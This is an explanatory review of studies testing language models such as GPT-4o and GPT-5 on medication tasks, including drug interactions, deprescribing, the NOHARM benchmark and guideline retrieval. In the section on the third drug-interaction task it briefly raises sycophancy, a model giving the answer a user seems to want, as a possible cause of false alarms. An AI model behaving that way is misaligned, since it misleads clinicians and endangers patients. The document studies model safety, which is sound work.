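Managing a drug regimen requires identifying the forms a drug comes in, writing an order for it and recognizing which drugs interact. In summer 2025, Henry and colleagues tested GPT-4o on each of these tasks separately, with no patient involved.

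In the first task, GPT-4o had to list every formulation (such as "200 mg tablet" or "2% cream") of 290 drugs sold in the United States. Its list was complete and correct for 138 drugs (47.6%, though the abstract gives 49%). On average, it left out 1.2 formulations per drug and invented 1.1. It made about six errors per drug with more than ten formulations, and less than one per drug with fewer than five.

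The paper also says that GPT-4o identified 65.6% of all formulations, which seems to be a mistake. GPT-4o listed 2,057 formulations, of which 330 didn't exist, so about 1,727 were right. That gives a precision of 84% and a recall of about 83%. The paper's count of 1,369 is what remains after also subtracting the formulations GPT-4o missed, which were never on its list. GPT-4o was therefore better at this task than the paper suggests, although it gave a complete list only about half the time.

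For the second task, GPT-4o wrote a full order for each of 38 drugs. Twenty-five orders (65.8%) were free of errors. Most of the others had only a poor abbreviation, but six contained an error about the drug itself. GPT-4o ordered 150 mg of ordinary bupropion, an antidepressant, twice a day. That schedule suits the slow-release version, and the ordinary tablet doesn't come in that strength. It also ordered the blood pressure drug hydralazine twice a day instead of three or four times. One of the poor abbreviations, "QIDAC", was invented and would mean taking the drug with each of four daily meals.

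The third task used 83 lists of three to six drugs, with one interaction or none in each list. The team asked GPT-4o about each list five times, and it had to name the interacting pair or answer that there was no interaction. It was right 54.7% of the time. A version that could search the web was right 69.2% of the time, but it did much worse on the 24 lists without an interaction. It was right in all five attempts on only two of those lists, compared with 15 for GPT-4o without search.

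Henry and colleagues suggest that the false alarms may come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. The web search could also cause them. Searching for several drugs and the word "interaction" will nearly always find a warning, and few people write pages to say that two drugs are safe together.

### Too few warnings, then too many

GPT-4 also did poorly on drug interactions in RxSafeBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Zhao and colleagues gave it 1,380 consultations in which it had to choose among three drugs while avoiding an interaction. It chose correctly in 30.4% of them, slightly below the 33% it would get by guessing. The wrong options were presumably attractive, such as the standard drug for the new complaint. Models generally did better at avoiding contraindicated drugs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 43.3% on contraindications but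 27.1% on interactions.

GPT-4 missed most of the interactions in real patients' drug lists. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a comparison of GPT-4 with three established interaction checkers. The standard method identified 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 identified 80.

GPT-5 had the opposite problem. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave it the drug lists of 101 intensive care patients in Turkey in September 2025. They told it to report only interactions serious enough that doctors should consider changing the treatment or avoid the combination. They then compared its answers with those of the interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference service for doctors.

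| UpToDate's view of the pairs GPT-5 reported | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Serious: consider changing treatment or avoid | 80 (11%) |
| Minor, or needs only monitoring | 297 (41%) |
| No known interaction | 349 (48%) |

That is about seven alerts per patient, of which UpToDate would have supported fewer than one. The patients took an average of eight drugs, which make 28 pairs, so GPT-5 flagged roughly a quarter of all possible pairs as serious. It still missed at least 25 interactions that UpToDate classified as serious, so it found at most 80 of 105, or 76%. Doctors who receive this many false alarms soon learn to ignore alerts, including the correct ones.

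Some of the 349 may be real interactions missing from UpToDate's database, but UpToDate would have to be wrong about hundreds of pairs for GPT-5's precision to be acceptable. The paper's main figures are less useful than these counts. Its "sensitivity" of 69.8% is how often the two systems gave the same severity label, not how many interactions GPT-5 found. The paper also reports that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious interaction according to UpToDate, which contradicts the paper's statement that the median patient had none.

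Differences in the questions may explain the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as much as differences between the models do. Ceylan and colleagues used an instruction to "identify any potential" interactions, which is likely to produce a long list.

### Stopping drugs in older patients

Polypharmacy usually means taking five or more drugs regularly. Some patients need them all, but each extra drug adds to the risk of side effects, falls and interactions. Deprescribing is the planned withdrawal of drugs whose likely harm outweighs their benefit. Expert panels have published lists of drugs to reconsider in older people, such as the American Beers criteria and the European STOPP criteria, but doctors in busy emergency departments rarely have time to go through them.

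*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could identify drugs that older patients should stop taking. The researchers gave it 81 criteria for stopping drugs and the records of 92 emergency patients aged 65 or over, who were taking 626 oral drugs between them. GPT-4o first picked out the criteria that concerned each patient's drugs, then used the patient's record to decide whether each criterion applied and the drug should be stopped.

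GPT-4o did well on the first step, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.90. When it disagreed with medical students doing the same task, emergency physicians sided with GPT-4o significantly more often. It did much worse on the second step, with a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.47, which means that more than half of its recommendations to stop a drug were wrong. Models in other tests had similar difficulty applying guideline recommendations that they could recognise.

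Some of the wrong recommendations came from missing information. The criteria advise stopping thiazides, a type of water tablet, in patients with gout or abnormal levels of certain blood salts. GPT-4o had no current salt levels for one patient and recommended stopping the drug because the patient had a history of kidney disease, which can disturb those levels. Other wrong recommendations came from faulty reasoning. One patient on the anticoagulant warfarin had a blood test showing slow clotting, which is the drug's intended effect. GPT-4o mistook this for a bleeding disorder and recommended stopping the warfarin. It also recommended stopping an anticoagulant in a patient who had recently had a blood clot, a mistake that could be fatal.

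GPT-4o's confidence was of limited use for spotting its errors. It never fell below 54.5% for these recommendations, even when they were wrong, and referring the least confident decisions to a doctor raised the F1 score only from 0.62 to 0.73. The task is also hard for people. Two medical students who applied the criteria to the same 75 drugs agreed only weakly on which to stop (kappa 0.33).

An earlier study by researchers at Mass General Brigham found a different bias. They gave ChatGPT vignettes of the same elderly patient, varying the degree of disability and whether the patient had a history of heart disease. Epocrates' *Can large language models help in polypharmacy management?* (2024) identifies the model as GPT-3.5 and reports that it recommended stopping an average of 2.67 to 3.67 of the patient's seven drugs, and more as disability increased. It always recommended stopping at least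 one drug when the patient had no history of heart disease, but its answer changed between sessions when the patient did.

GPT-3.5 tended to recommend stopping pain medicines rather than statins or blood pressure drugs. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds ChatGPT Shows Promise as Medication Management Tool* describes this as a tendency to disregard pain. Stopping a painkiller can be reasonable, since opioids can cause falls and ibuprofen can cause bleeding. But a statin mostly prevents illness years later, while a painkiller may be what lets a frail patient get out of bed. Medical writing covers the dangers of painkillers and the benefits of statins at length, but contains much less about which drugs a particular patient would rather keep, which a doctor can find out by asking.

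### Newer models and real patients' records

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 prescribing decisions from the records of 584 hospital patients. For each decision, the model gets the patient's history, allergies and home drugs, then a timeline of test results, scans and earlier orders. It must pick what the doctors ordered next, including dose and route, from a list with five wrong options.

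Each wrong option would suit a slightly different patient. For someone with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, a wrong option might be amoxicillin-clavulanate, which is a sensible choice for pneumonia but contains a penicillin. The level of detail in drug codes also matters. Earlier benchmarks gave the anticoagulants heparin and enoxaparin the same code, although only heparin is safe in severe kidney disease.

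GPT-4o had an F1 score of 58.9, despite scoring over 89% on a well-known set of medical exam questions. The best F1 score of any model was 77.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, chose exactly the right set of orders in 46.1% of cases. Models did worse late in a hospital stay, when the record was longer, and some of their errors came from overlooking facts stated in it. The reference standard is again whatever the doctors ordered, but a physician who reviewed 95 of the wrong options judged 92 clearly inappropriate and the other three debatable.

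Detecting that a drug regimen has a problem seems easier than identifying exactly what the problem is. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a model-based system reviewed the drugs of 277 British patients. It flagged all 206 patients in whom a clinician found problems that needed action, and 12 of the 71 patients without a problem. It identified the issues fully correctly in 121 of the 206 patients (59%). In another 57 it mixed right and wrong issues, and in the remaining 28 everything it reported was right but it missed something else. A doctor who fixed only what the system listed would have left some patients on a dangerous drug or changed a drug that was fine.

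Judging a single drug is easier still, because it involves fewer possible interactions than writing a whole regimen, as GPT-4 had to do for the intensive care patients. Checking one new drug against a list of 14 means considering 14 pairs, while prescribing all 15 means considering 105. In *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), two experts rated how well GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, assessed whether a proposed drug suited each of 12 invented patients with other illnesses. With access to product information, the model averaged between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5 on all five measures, including detecting interactions, but 12 patients is a small sample.

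## Omitted care and the severity of harm

A model that told every patient to rest and drink water would rarely make an error of commission, but some of its patients would go without an antibiotic or an urgent scan they needed. To catch these omissions, researchers need a list of what each patient should have received, and someone with medical training has to check that list case by case.

That work is slow, and some researchers do without it. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models rate answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, from false information to needless expense. The researchers called an answer critical if the median rating for any kind of harm reached 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it did for 13.4% of the answers to US exam questions. The instructions told the models to look for incomplete information but gave them no list of what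 a complete answer would contain. One of the five, Ministral-14B, had also written the answers, so it probably had the same gaps in knowledge when it rated them.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in December 2025 with results for 31 models. The July 2026 version covers 45 models and four commercial AI tools for doctors, and adds a randomised study of physicians.

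### The cases and the list of actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a specialist answers a primary care doctor's written message about a patient without seeing the patient. Wu and colleagues narrowed 16,399 consultations to 149 candidates. Specialists reviewed each one, and a single rejection excluded it. The final set has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. The team altered ages, test values and other details so that nobody could identify the patients. In 61% of cases the reviewers also adjusted the recommendations or added missing information, so the cases are somewhat tidier than the original messages.

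The team then asked eight language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, to suggest good and bad actions for every case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. The actions are specific, such as starting a named antibiotic at a stated dose for five days. A panel of 29 physicians, including 23 specialists, rated the actions. Three of them independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

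The physicians used a nine-point scale that reflects both whether the action's benefits outweigh its harms and how badly a mistake could hurt the patient.

| Rating | Judgement | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe if omitted |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate if omitted |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild if omitted |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild if recommended |
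| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate if recommended |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe if recommended |

Using one number for both questions can hide potential harm. A risky operation that might save or kill a patient could reasonably get a 5, and the benchmark would then count no harm whether or not the model recommended it.

For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three physicians' ratings were within two points of each other. This is looser agreement than it sounds, because two points separate mild harm from severe. Wu and colleagues therefore counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down one level. This rule makes their severe-harm figures conservative.

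According to the benchmark's public repository, ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a model receives instructions and one case as plain text and writes a management plan in its own words. The sample answer, for a patient who reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, recommends urgent referral to an allergist and no further doses until the allergist agrees.

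One language model then matches the actions in the plan to the physicians' list, and another checks the matches. The models' verdicts agreed with those of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

### Scoring one case

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with an uncomplicated urinary infection. The actions in this table follow their example, but the ratings are invented.

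| Action | Ratings | Possible harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic | 8, 8, 8 | Moderate if omitted | 8 |
| Tell the patient when to come back | 9, 9, 8 | Moderate if omitted | 8 |
| Order a urine test | 7, 7, 7 | Mild if omitted | 1 |
| Order a CT scan | 3, 3, 3 | Mild if recommended | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2, 2, 2 | Moderate if recommended | 8 |

Two of the physicians thought that failing to tell the patient when to come back could cause severe harm. The third did not, so the omission counts as moderate.

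Suppose a model orders the urine test and the CT scan and tells the patient when to come back, but leaves out the antibiotic. The weights add up to 9 (1 + 8) for its two correct actions, 10 for all three of its actions, and 17 for the three actions the patient needed.

Precision = 9/10 = 0.90

Recall = 9/17 = 0.53

F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.53 / (0.90 + 0.53) = 0.67

If the model had left out the urine test instead of the antibiotic, precision and recall would both be 16/17 and F1 would be 0.94. Ordinary F1 would be 0.67 in both cases because it counts every action equally. Severity weighting also penalizes the inappropriate opioid more than the inappropriate scan. If the model had left out the urine test and prescribed the opioid instead of ordering the scan, its precision would have been 0.67 rather than 0.94.

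An action that the plan only partly covers earns half its weight, and uncertain actions carry a weight of one-third. Severe errors have a weight of 24, but Wu and colleagues also give any answer that contains one a score of zero for the whole case. If all three physicians had rated the antibiotic 9, the model that left it out would have scored zero. They also reduce the recall of very long answers, since a model could otherwise score well by recommending as many actions as possible.

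The weights of 1, 8 and 24 have no medical basis. The team tried many combinations and chose one where small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a severe error isn't necessarily 24 times as bad as a mild one. A model's F1 on NOHARM is therefore useful mainly for comparing it with other models. The share of cases with a severe error is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the weights.

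### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The main results cover 20 recent models and the four clinical tools. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. For comparison, Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing for any patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

So all of the systems were better than doing nothing. A doctor who does nothing can make only errors of omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must include at least one action that all three physicians considered vital. In the other 63 or so, no omission could count as severe. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out something vital in about 20 cases, more than half of the 37 or so where it could have.

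There is less information about models of GPT-4's generation. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, a report on the December version, GPT-4o mini made 40.1 severe errors per 100 cases and GPT-5 made 14.5. These figures count errors, and one answer can contain several, so GPT-4o mini's figure can be far above that version's maximum of 22.2% of cases. GPT-4o mini's result is probably worse than the full GPT-4o's would have been. The selection of models changed between December and July, so the rise in the maximum from 22.2% to 24.6% doesn't show that models became more dangerous.

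Newer models do better on NOHARM, but they have improved less on it than on medical exam questions, where the best now score close to the maximum. Exam results are also a poor way to choose among good models. Wu and colleagues compared NOHARM with six other benchmarks and found that, among the top half of models on each, scores were almost unrelated to how often a model made severe errors.

### Omissions, commissions and drugs

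Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Nearly every model had lower recall than precision, so what the models recommended was usually right but incomplete. Omissions also made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models. The odds that a severe error was an omission were about 1.3 times as high for each standard deviation decrease in a model's F1 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.64).

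The true share of omissions may be somewhat lower than 80%, because the method finds them more reliably than commissions. The benchmark always counts an omission when a model leaves out an action on the list. But it doesn't count a dangerous recommendation that is missing from the list because none of the eight models had suggested it when the team drew the list up. Graders may also record an omission when a plan implies an action without stating it. The benchmark penalizes needless tests only lightly, since the physicians rated only medical harm to the patient and many wasteful actions ended up in the uncertain range. Still, these effects would have to be very large to reverse the result, because omissions outnumber commissions by more than four to one.

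Wu and colleagues divide the actions into tests, drugs, advice to the patient, follow-up and procedures. They report that many of the omissions were of advice and follow-up, but the text of the paper gives no percentages for the five types. Wrongly recommended drugs must account for only a small part of the severe errors, however. Commissions made up less than a fifth of those errors, so even the worst system would have recommended something potentially severely harmful in at most about 5 of 100 cases, and some of those recommendations would have been for tests or procedures. It is harder to say how often a model risked harm by leaving out a drug, because the omission figure covers all five types.

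This is consistent with the high rates of inappropriate drugs in the simulated-patient studies. Those studies also counted needless but harmless drugs, which would barely change a model's score on NOHARM. A model can recommend too many drugs and still omit the most important action.

Much of what was omitted was advice and follow-up, so the errors look less alarming, though not harmless. A patient with a urinary infection who isn't told to come back if she develops a fever may wait at home while the infection reaches her kidneys. But many doctors give such warnings by habit, without needing a model to remind them. An omitted scan or referral is more worrying, because the doctor who wrote to the specialist was unsure what to do and might not think of it either.

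### Clinical tools and second opinions

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. They use retrieval, which means they search medical sources and give the relevant passages to a language model along with the question. As a group, they also had a higher F1 than the four best general models, whichever prompt the team used. A prompt that encouraged complete answers narrowed the gap by improving the general models and making the clinical tools worse. Some of the general models' omissions were therefore due to the length of their answers rather than gaps in their medical knowledge.

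It isn't clear how much of the clinical tools' advantage comes from retrieval, because Wu and colleagues compared finished products, whose makers also choose the underlying model and write detailed instructions for it. But in a study at NYU Langone Health that used other tests, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The general models may have seen some of the exam questions in training, and OpenAI had created one of the benchmarks. Prior exposure is less of a problem for NOHARM because part of it is private. Even so, the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that a product sold to doctors is safer than a general model.

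Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools. AMBOSS nevertheless announced that it had ranked first in the benchmark, and so did Doximity, in a post by its head of medical AI (Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*). The benchmark is too small to show which of several good tools is the safest, because a tool with severe errors in 3 of 100 independent cases would have a 95% interval for its severe error rate from about 1% to 8.5%.

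The team also tested the tools by having a person type the cases into the products. On the 100 original cases, the results were worse than those through the programming interface wherever both were available. The tests were some weeks apart, which may explain part of the difference. But doctors type their questions into the products too, so the published scores may be too favourable.

Another way to catch omissions is to have one model review another's plan. Wu and colleagues had models revise their own plans, revise each other's in turn, or combine several plans into one. The best combinations did better than the general models alone, and GPT-5.5 produced the final version in all of the top three. Results depended on which models were used and in what order, and a poorly chosen combination could do worse than a single good model.

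### Irrelevant details

For each case, the specialists chose ten changes to the patient's description, such as an extra item in the medical history, that would not affect the right advice. This produced the benchmark's 1,000 variants. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases. Scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general models, and proportionally less for strong models than for weak ones.

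Part of the loss may be random variation. One measure takes a model's worst score among a case's variants, and the worst of ten scores will usually be lower than a single score even if the model reads the same text every time. Asking each model the original question ten times would measure this effect. The cause of the loss hardly matters to a patient, since advice that depends on chance is no better than advice that depends on an irrelevant detail.

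A model's results on different versions of the same case were so similar that the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases, by a rough calculation from the correlations in the paper. Wu and colleagues' confidence intervals account for this.

### Physicians assisted by GPT-5.4

In the randomised study, 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references and internet searches but no AI. For another two they could use a GPT-5.4 chat window, and for the remaining two they could use anything, including AI. The order varied between physicians. The same software scored their plans against the same lists.

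Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. The gains were modest, partly because some physicians never used the AI available to them. The gap between physicians who used it and those who didn't was larger, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the benefit, because physicians chose when to use it and may have done so on the cases where it helped most.

Most physicians who used the chat window sent a single message, and those who sent more did no better. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, so physicians with AI still scored below many models working alone. They also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added GPT-5.4's good suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's.

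A physician probably couldn't achieve that result in practice, because the calculation adds the suggestions that the expert panel had approved, whereas a physician reading GPT-5.4's answer has to work out which ones are good. Some of the omissions may also have been deliberate, or a matter of writing style. A physician who always tells patients when to come back may not write it down, whereas a model writes down nearly everything it would recommend. Giving both almost the same instructions reduces this problem but doesn't remove physicians' habit of writing short notes. The study is good evidence that access to GPT-5.4 improved the written plans, and weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 alone would have given better care than the physicians.

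The physicians had volunteered through social media and hospital mailing lists, and nearly half already used AI often or daily. Less experienced users might have gained less or followed the advice more readily, including when it was wrong.

### Potential harm and real patients

No patients were treated on this advice. A severe error on NOHARM means that three physicians believed a patient could come to severe harm if a doctor followed the plan exactly and did nothing else. In practice, some patients would recover without the missing test, others would return when they got worse, and doctors would add some of what the model left out. The rate of actual harm would therefore probably be well below 24.6% for the worst system, but the benchmark doesn't measure how far below. Wu and colleagues describe their figures as indicators for these cases rather than rates to expect in a clinic. *Toward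 a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly notes that most comparisons of AI with physicians use simulated vignettes or structured case narratives, so they don't establish safety in real care.

The cases are outpatient problems that puzzled a primary care doctor but were rarely urgent, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or to simple complaints. The ratings reflect practice in academic medical centres, and doctors at a clinic without quick access to scans or specialists might reasonably choose a different plan.

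Models had to answer from a single written message and couldn't ask questions or check the patient's record. This may have lowered their scores, because a specialist in a real consultation can often check the record. The missing information that the team added would have raised their scores. The text-only format is a particular limitation in dermatology, because someone must first look at the rash and describe it, and a doctor who can describe it accurately has already done much of the work of diagnosing it.

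## Supplying the guideline text and changing the prompt

Some of the errors described so far occur because what the model learned in training was incomplete or outdated. Doctors can't retrain GPT-4, but they can give it the guideline along with the question, or reword the question. Supplying theguideline has helped in most tests, sometimes a great deal, while rewording the question has had smaller and less predictable effects.

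### How retrieval works

A hospital may use dozens of guidelines, some of them hundreds of pages long. Retrieval picks out the relevant passages in four steps:

1. Software cuts each guideline into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. A second model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the software picks the passages whose vectors are closest to it.
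4. The software adds those passages to the prompt, and the language model answers from them.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 1) and two passages are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the similarities are 7/7.07 = 0.99 and 6/10 = 0.60, so the software picks the first passage. *Proof-of-concept study of a small language model chatbot for breast cancer* describes a German chatbot that searches its guideline by meaning this way and tells the model to answer strictly from the passages found.

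The search finds text that resembles the question, which isn't always the text that answers it. If a doctor asks about dabigatran for atrial fibrillation, the closest passage may recommend the drug, while the warning about failing kidneys is in another chapter. Short passages are more likely to separate a recommendation from its exceptions, and long ones include irrelevant material.

Even when the search works perfectly, the edition it searches may be outdated. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), which describes a bowel cancer model called GatorOnco, does name the editions used: version 4.2025 of the US colon cancer guideline and version 3.2025 of the rectal one. These guidelines can change several times a year, as the version numbers suggest.

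The first step, extracting plain text from a PDF, can damage tables and flowcharts. The software may separate a dose from the patient it applies to, or drop the arrows that connect one decision to the next.

A model given the right passage can still apply it to the wrong patient. According to *Generative AI and medical oncologists*, GPT-4 sometimes recommended aromatase inhibitors, which lower oestrogen, for patients with ductal carcinoma in situ (a very early breast cancer) whom the Italian guideline excludes from that treatment. The article attributes this to how often the guideline recommends these drugs for other patients. Retrieval could make such a mistake worse by returning several passages that recommend the drug and missing the one that rules it out.

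### Hepatitis B: a guideline too new for GPT-4

The World Health Organization published a new guideline on chronic hepatitis B on March 29, 2024. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) began testing GPT-4 on it five days later for *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*. They wrote five vignettes for which the new guideline and its 2015 predecessor give different advice. One describes a 36-year-old man with 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood and a raised liver enzyme. He qualifies for treatment under the new threshold of 2,000 units but not under the old one of 20,000.

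GPT-4 answered each question without the 2024 guideline, then with the whole PDF attached in ChatGPT. Seven physicians (two board-certified internists and five residents) judged whether the answers agreed with the guideline. Agreement rose from 18 of 35 ratings (51%) to 32 of 35 (91%). The average score for clear and precise wording rose from 1.86 to 2.86 out of 3.

The 51% is surprisingly high, because GPT-4 was almost certainly not trained on the new guideline and should have failed nearly every case if it had repeated the old one. Some of its answers were probably vague enough to fit both editions, which would also explain the low score for clarity. The physicians agreed only moderately about which answers followed the guideline.

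The 40-point gain is a poor guide to other questions, because the team deliberately chose cases where the advice had changed. GPT-4 also gave its second answer in the same chat as the first, so part of the gain could come from having another try.

Three of the 35 ratings were still unfavourable when GPT-4 had the guideline. Siepmann and colleagues report scores rather than individual mistakes, but the lowest-rated case, with and without the guideline, involved a pregnant woman in an area without tests for viral DNA. Under the new guideline, doctors there "may" consider preventive tenofovir, an antiviral drug. A model can easily turn a conditional recommendation like this into a firm one.

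### US and European cancer guidelines

A larger test used guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the European Society for Medical Oncology. In *GPT-4 for Information Retrieval and Comparison of Medical Oncology Guidelines*, Ferber, Wiest and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about pancreatic, liver and metastatic bowel cancer, with and without retrieval, and checked each statement in its answers against the original documents.

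| GPT-4's statements | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93 (57%) | 184 (84%) |
| Inaccurate | 29 (18%) | 28 (13%) |
| Wrong | 41 (25%) | 6 (3%) |
| Total | 163 | 218 |

Retrieval removed most of the wrong statements but hardly changed the number of inaccurate ones. Doctors may find the inaccurate statements harder to spot because they are nearly right.

In a 2025 follow-up, Ferber and colleagues gave GPT-4 a guideline search and other specialised oncology tools. On 20 realistic patient cases, its decision-making accuracy rose from 30.3% to 87.2%. Some of that gain must have come from the other tools, which GPT-4 alone could not use to examine the patient's data. The system cited the relevant guidelines accurately only 75.5% of the time, so a doctor would still have to check the source.

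### Hepatitis C and the cost of a badly formatted guideline

The format of a guideline can matter almost as much as whether the model has it. *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the European hepatitis C guideline in a series of improved formats. It asked 20 questions: ten about the main text, five about tables and five about patient cases. Judging by the percentages, GPT-4 Turbo answered each question five times.

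| What GPT-4 Turbo had | All answers correct | Text | Tables | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Guideline as published | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Cleaned text, tables as data files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Consistent structure, tables as written lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| The same, with a tailored prompt | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Supplying the guideline added 24 points to overall accuracy, and reformatting it added another 23. Rewriting tables as lists produced the largest gain in accuracy on tables. In a separate check, GPT-4 read the guideline's tables and figures as images and extracted the right information only 16% of the time.

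The tailored prompt helped GPT-4 Turbo follow the structure of the rewritten document. Adding 54 sample questions with answers made no further difference.

The 99% is close to a best case. It comes from only 20 questions about a guideline that the team prepared by hand, and GPT-4 Turbo received the whole document, so it did not depend on a search to find the right passages. Newer models read images better and may need less of this preparation, but a hospital would be wise to test its own system on tables before relying on it.

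### Finding prescribing errors

Retrieval helped much less with a harder task. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support*, hid 61 prescribing errors in 23 complex vignettes from 12 specialties. They based the errors on reports from a Singapore hospital, and an expert panel judged that 29.5% of the errors could cause serious harm. GPT-4 had to name the drug involved and recommend a change.

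The team built two retrieval systems from drug reference texts and the hospital's own protocols. The simpler one supplied five passages per search. The more complex one cut the documents into passages of three sizes, merged neighbouring passages where useful and supplied 20 per search. The numbers of errors and false alarms in the table are calculated from the paper's averages over three runs.

| | GPT-4 alone | Simple retrieval | Elaborate retrieval |
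|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, of 61 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| False alarms | 32 | 32 | 56 |
| Precision | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Simple retrieval found about four more errors without adding false alarms. Elaborate retrieval found another four but added 24 false alarms, so the team chose the simple system. Even at the better recall of 0.43, GPT-4 missed more than half of the errors with the relevant documents available. To find most of them, it needed to connect a dose or an interaction with details elsewhere in the patient's notes.

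Junior pharmacists who could see the simple system's output found 54.1% of the errors, while the system alone found 31.1%. That comparison doesn't show whether the system helped them, because they might have found as many without it.

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the team's later version, compared all three arrangements on 40 vignettes from 16 specialties, which contained 91 errors. Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of vignettes with a model's output and a different set without it.

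| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The differences in the share of errors found were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With only six pharmacists, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Its statistical test made this more likely because it treated the arrangements as unrelated groups, although the same pharmacists worked both with and without the model. With the model's help, they found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times the share they found without it.

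These comparisons used Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval, so the study's main result is evidence about pharmacists working with a model, not about retrieval. Retrieval improved the accuracy of the other four models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but Claude's fell slightly, from 51% to 49%. Ong and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages, or conflicts between the passages and what Claude had already learned, may have cancelled out the benefit.

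Pharmacists found 43% of dosing errors with the model's help and 52% without it. The earlier version also reported a decline in the detection of dosing errors, which the team attributed partly to dose tables that GPT-4 misread. Claude had no retrieved tables to misread, so misread tables can't be the whole explanation.

### Four ways to ask about osteoarthritis

Changing a prompt is easier than supplying a document. In *Prompt engineering in consistency and reliability with the evidence-based guideline for LLMs*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four prompt wordings on 34 recommendations from a US guideline on knee osteoarthritis. (They are a different team from Wang and Chen, who tested heart recommendations.) As in the other osteoarthritis study, the models had to rate each recommendation rather than produce it. They used the guideline's four-level scale of evidence, which runs from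 consensus through limited and moderate to strong.

The first wording asked only for the rating. The second added an instruction to work step by step, and the third listed the steps. The fourth told the model to imagine three medical experts who work through the steps separately, then discuss their reasoning, go back over it and agree. The team asked each question five times in nine set-ups of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard.

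GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website did best with the three-experts wording, matching the guideline in 62.9% of answers. Its worst wording scored 50.6%. The guideline rates the evidence for 16 of the 34 recommendations as limited, so always answering "limited" would have scored 47%, which makes both scores less impressive. The 62.9% is also the best of 36 combinations of model and wording, so it is probably partly due to luck.

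The breakdown by level of evidence is more informative:

| GPT-4's wording | Strong evidence | Limited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 30% | 82.5% |
| Listed steps | 75% | 50% |
| Three experts | 77.5% | 75% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 seems to have underrated strong evidence. Listing the steps largely corrected this, but GPT-4 then misjudged more of the limited evidence. It did well on both only with the three-experts prompt, and with every prompt it rated at most 40% of the moderate evidence correctly.

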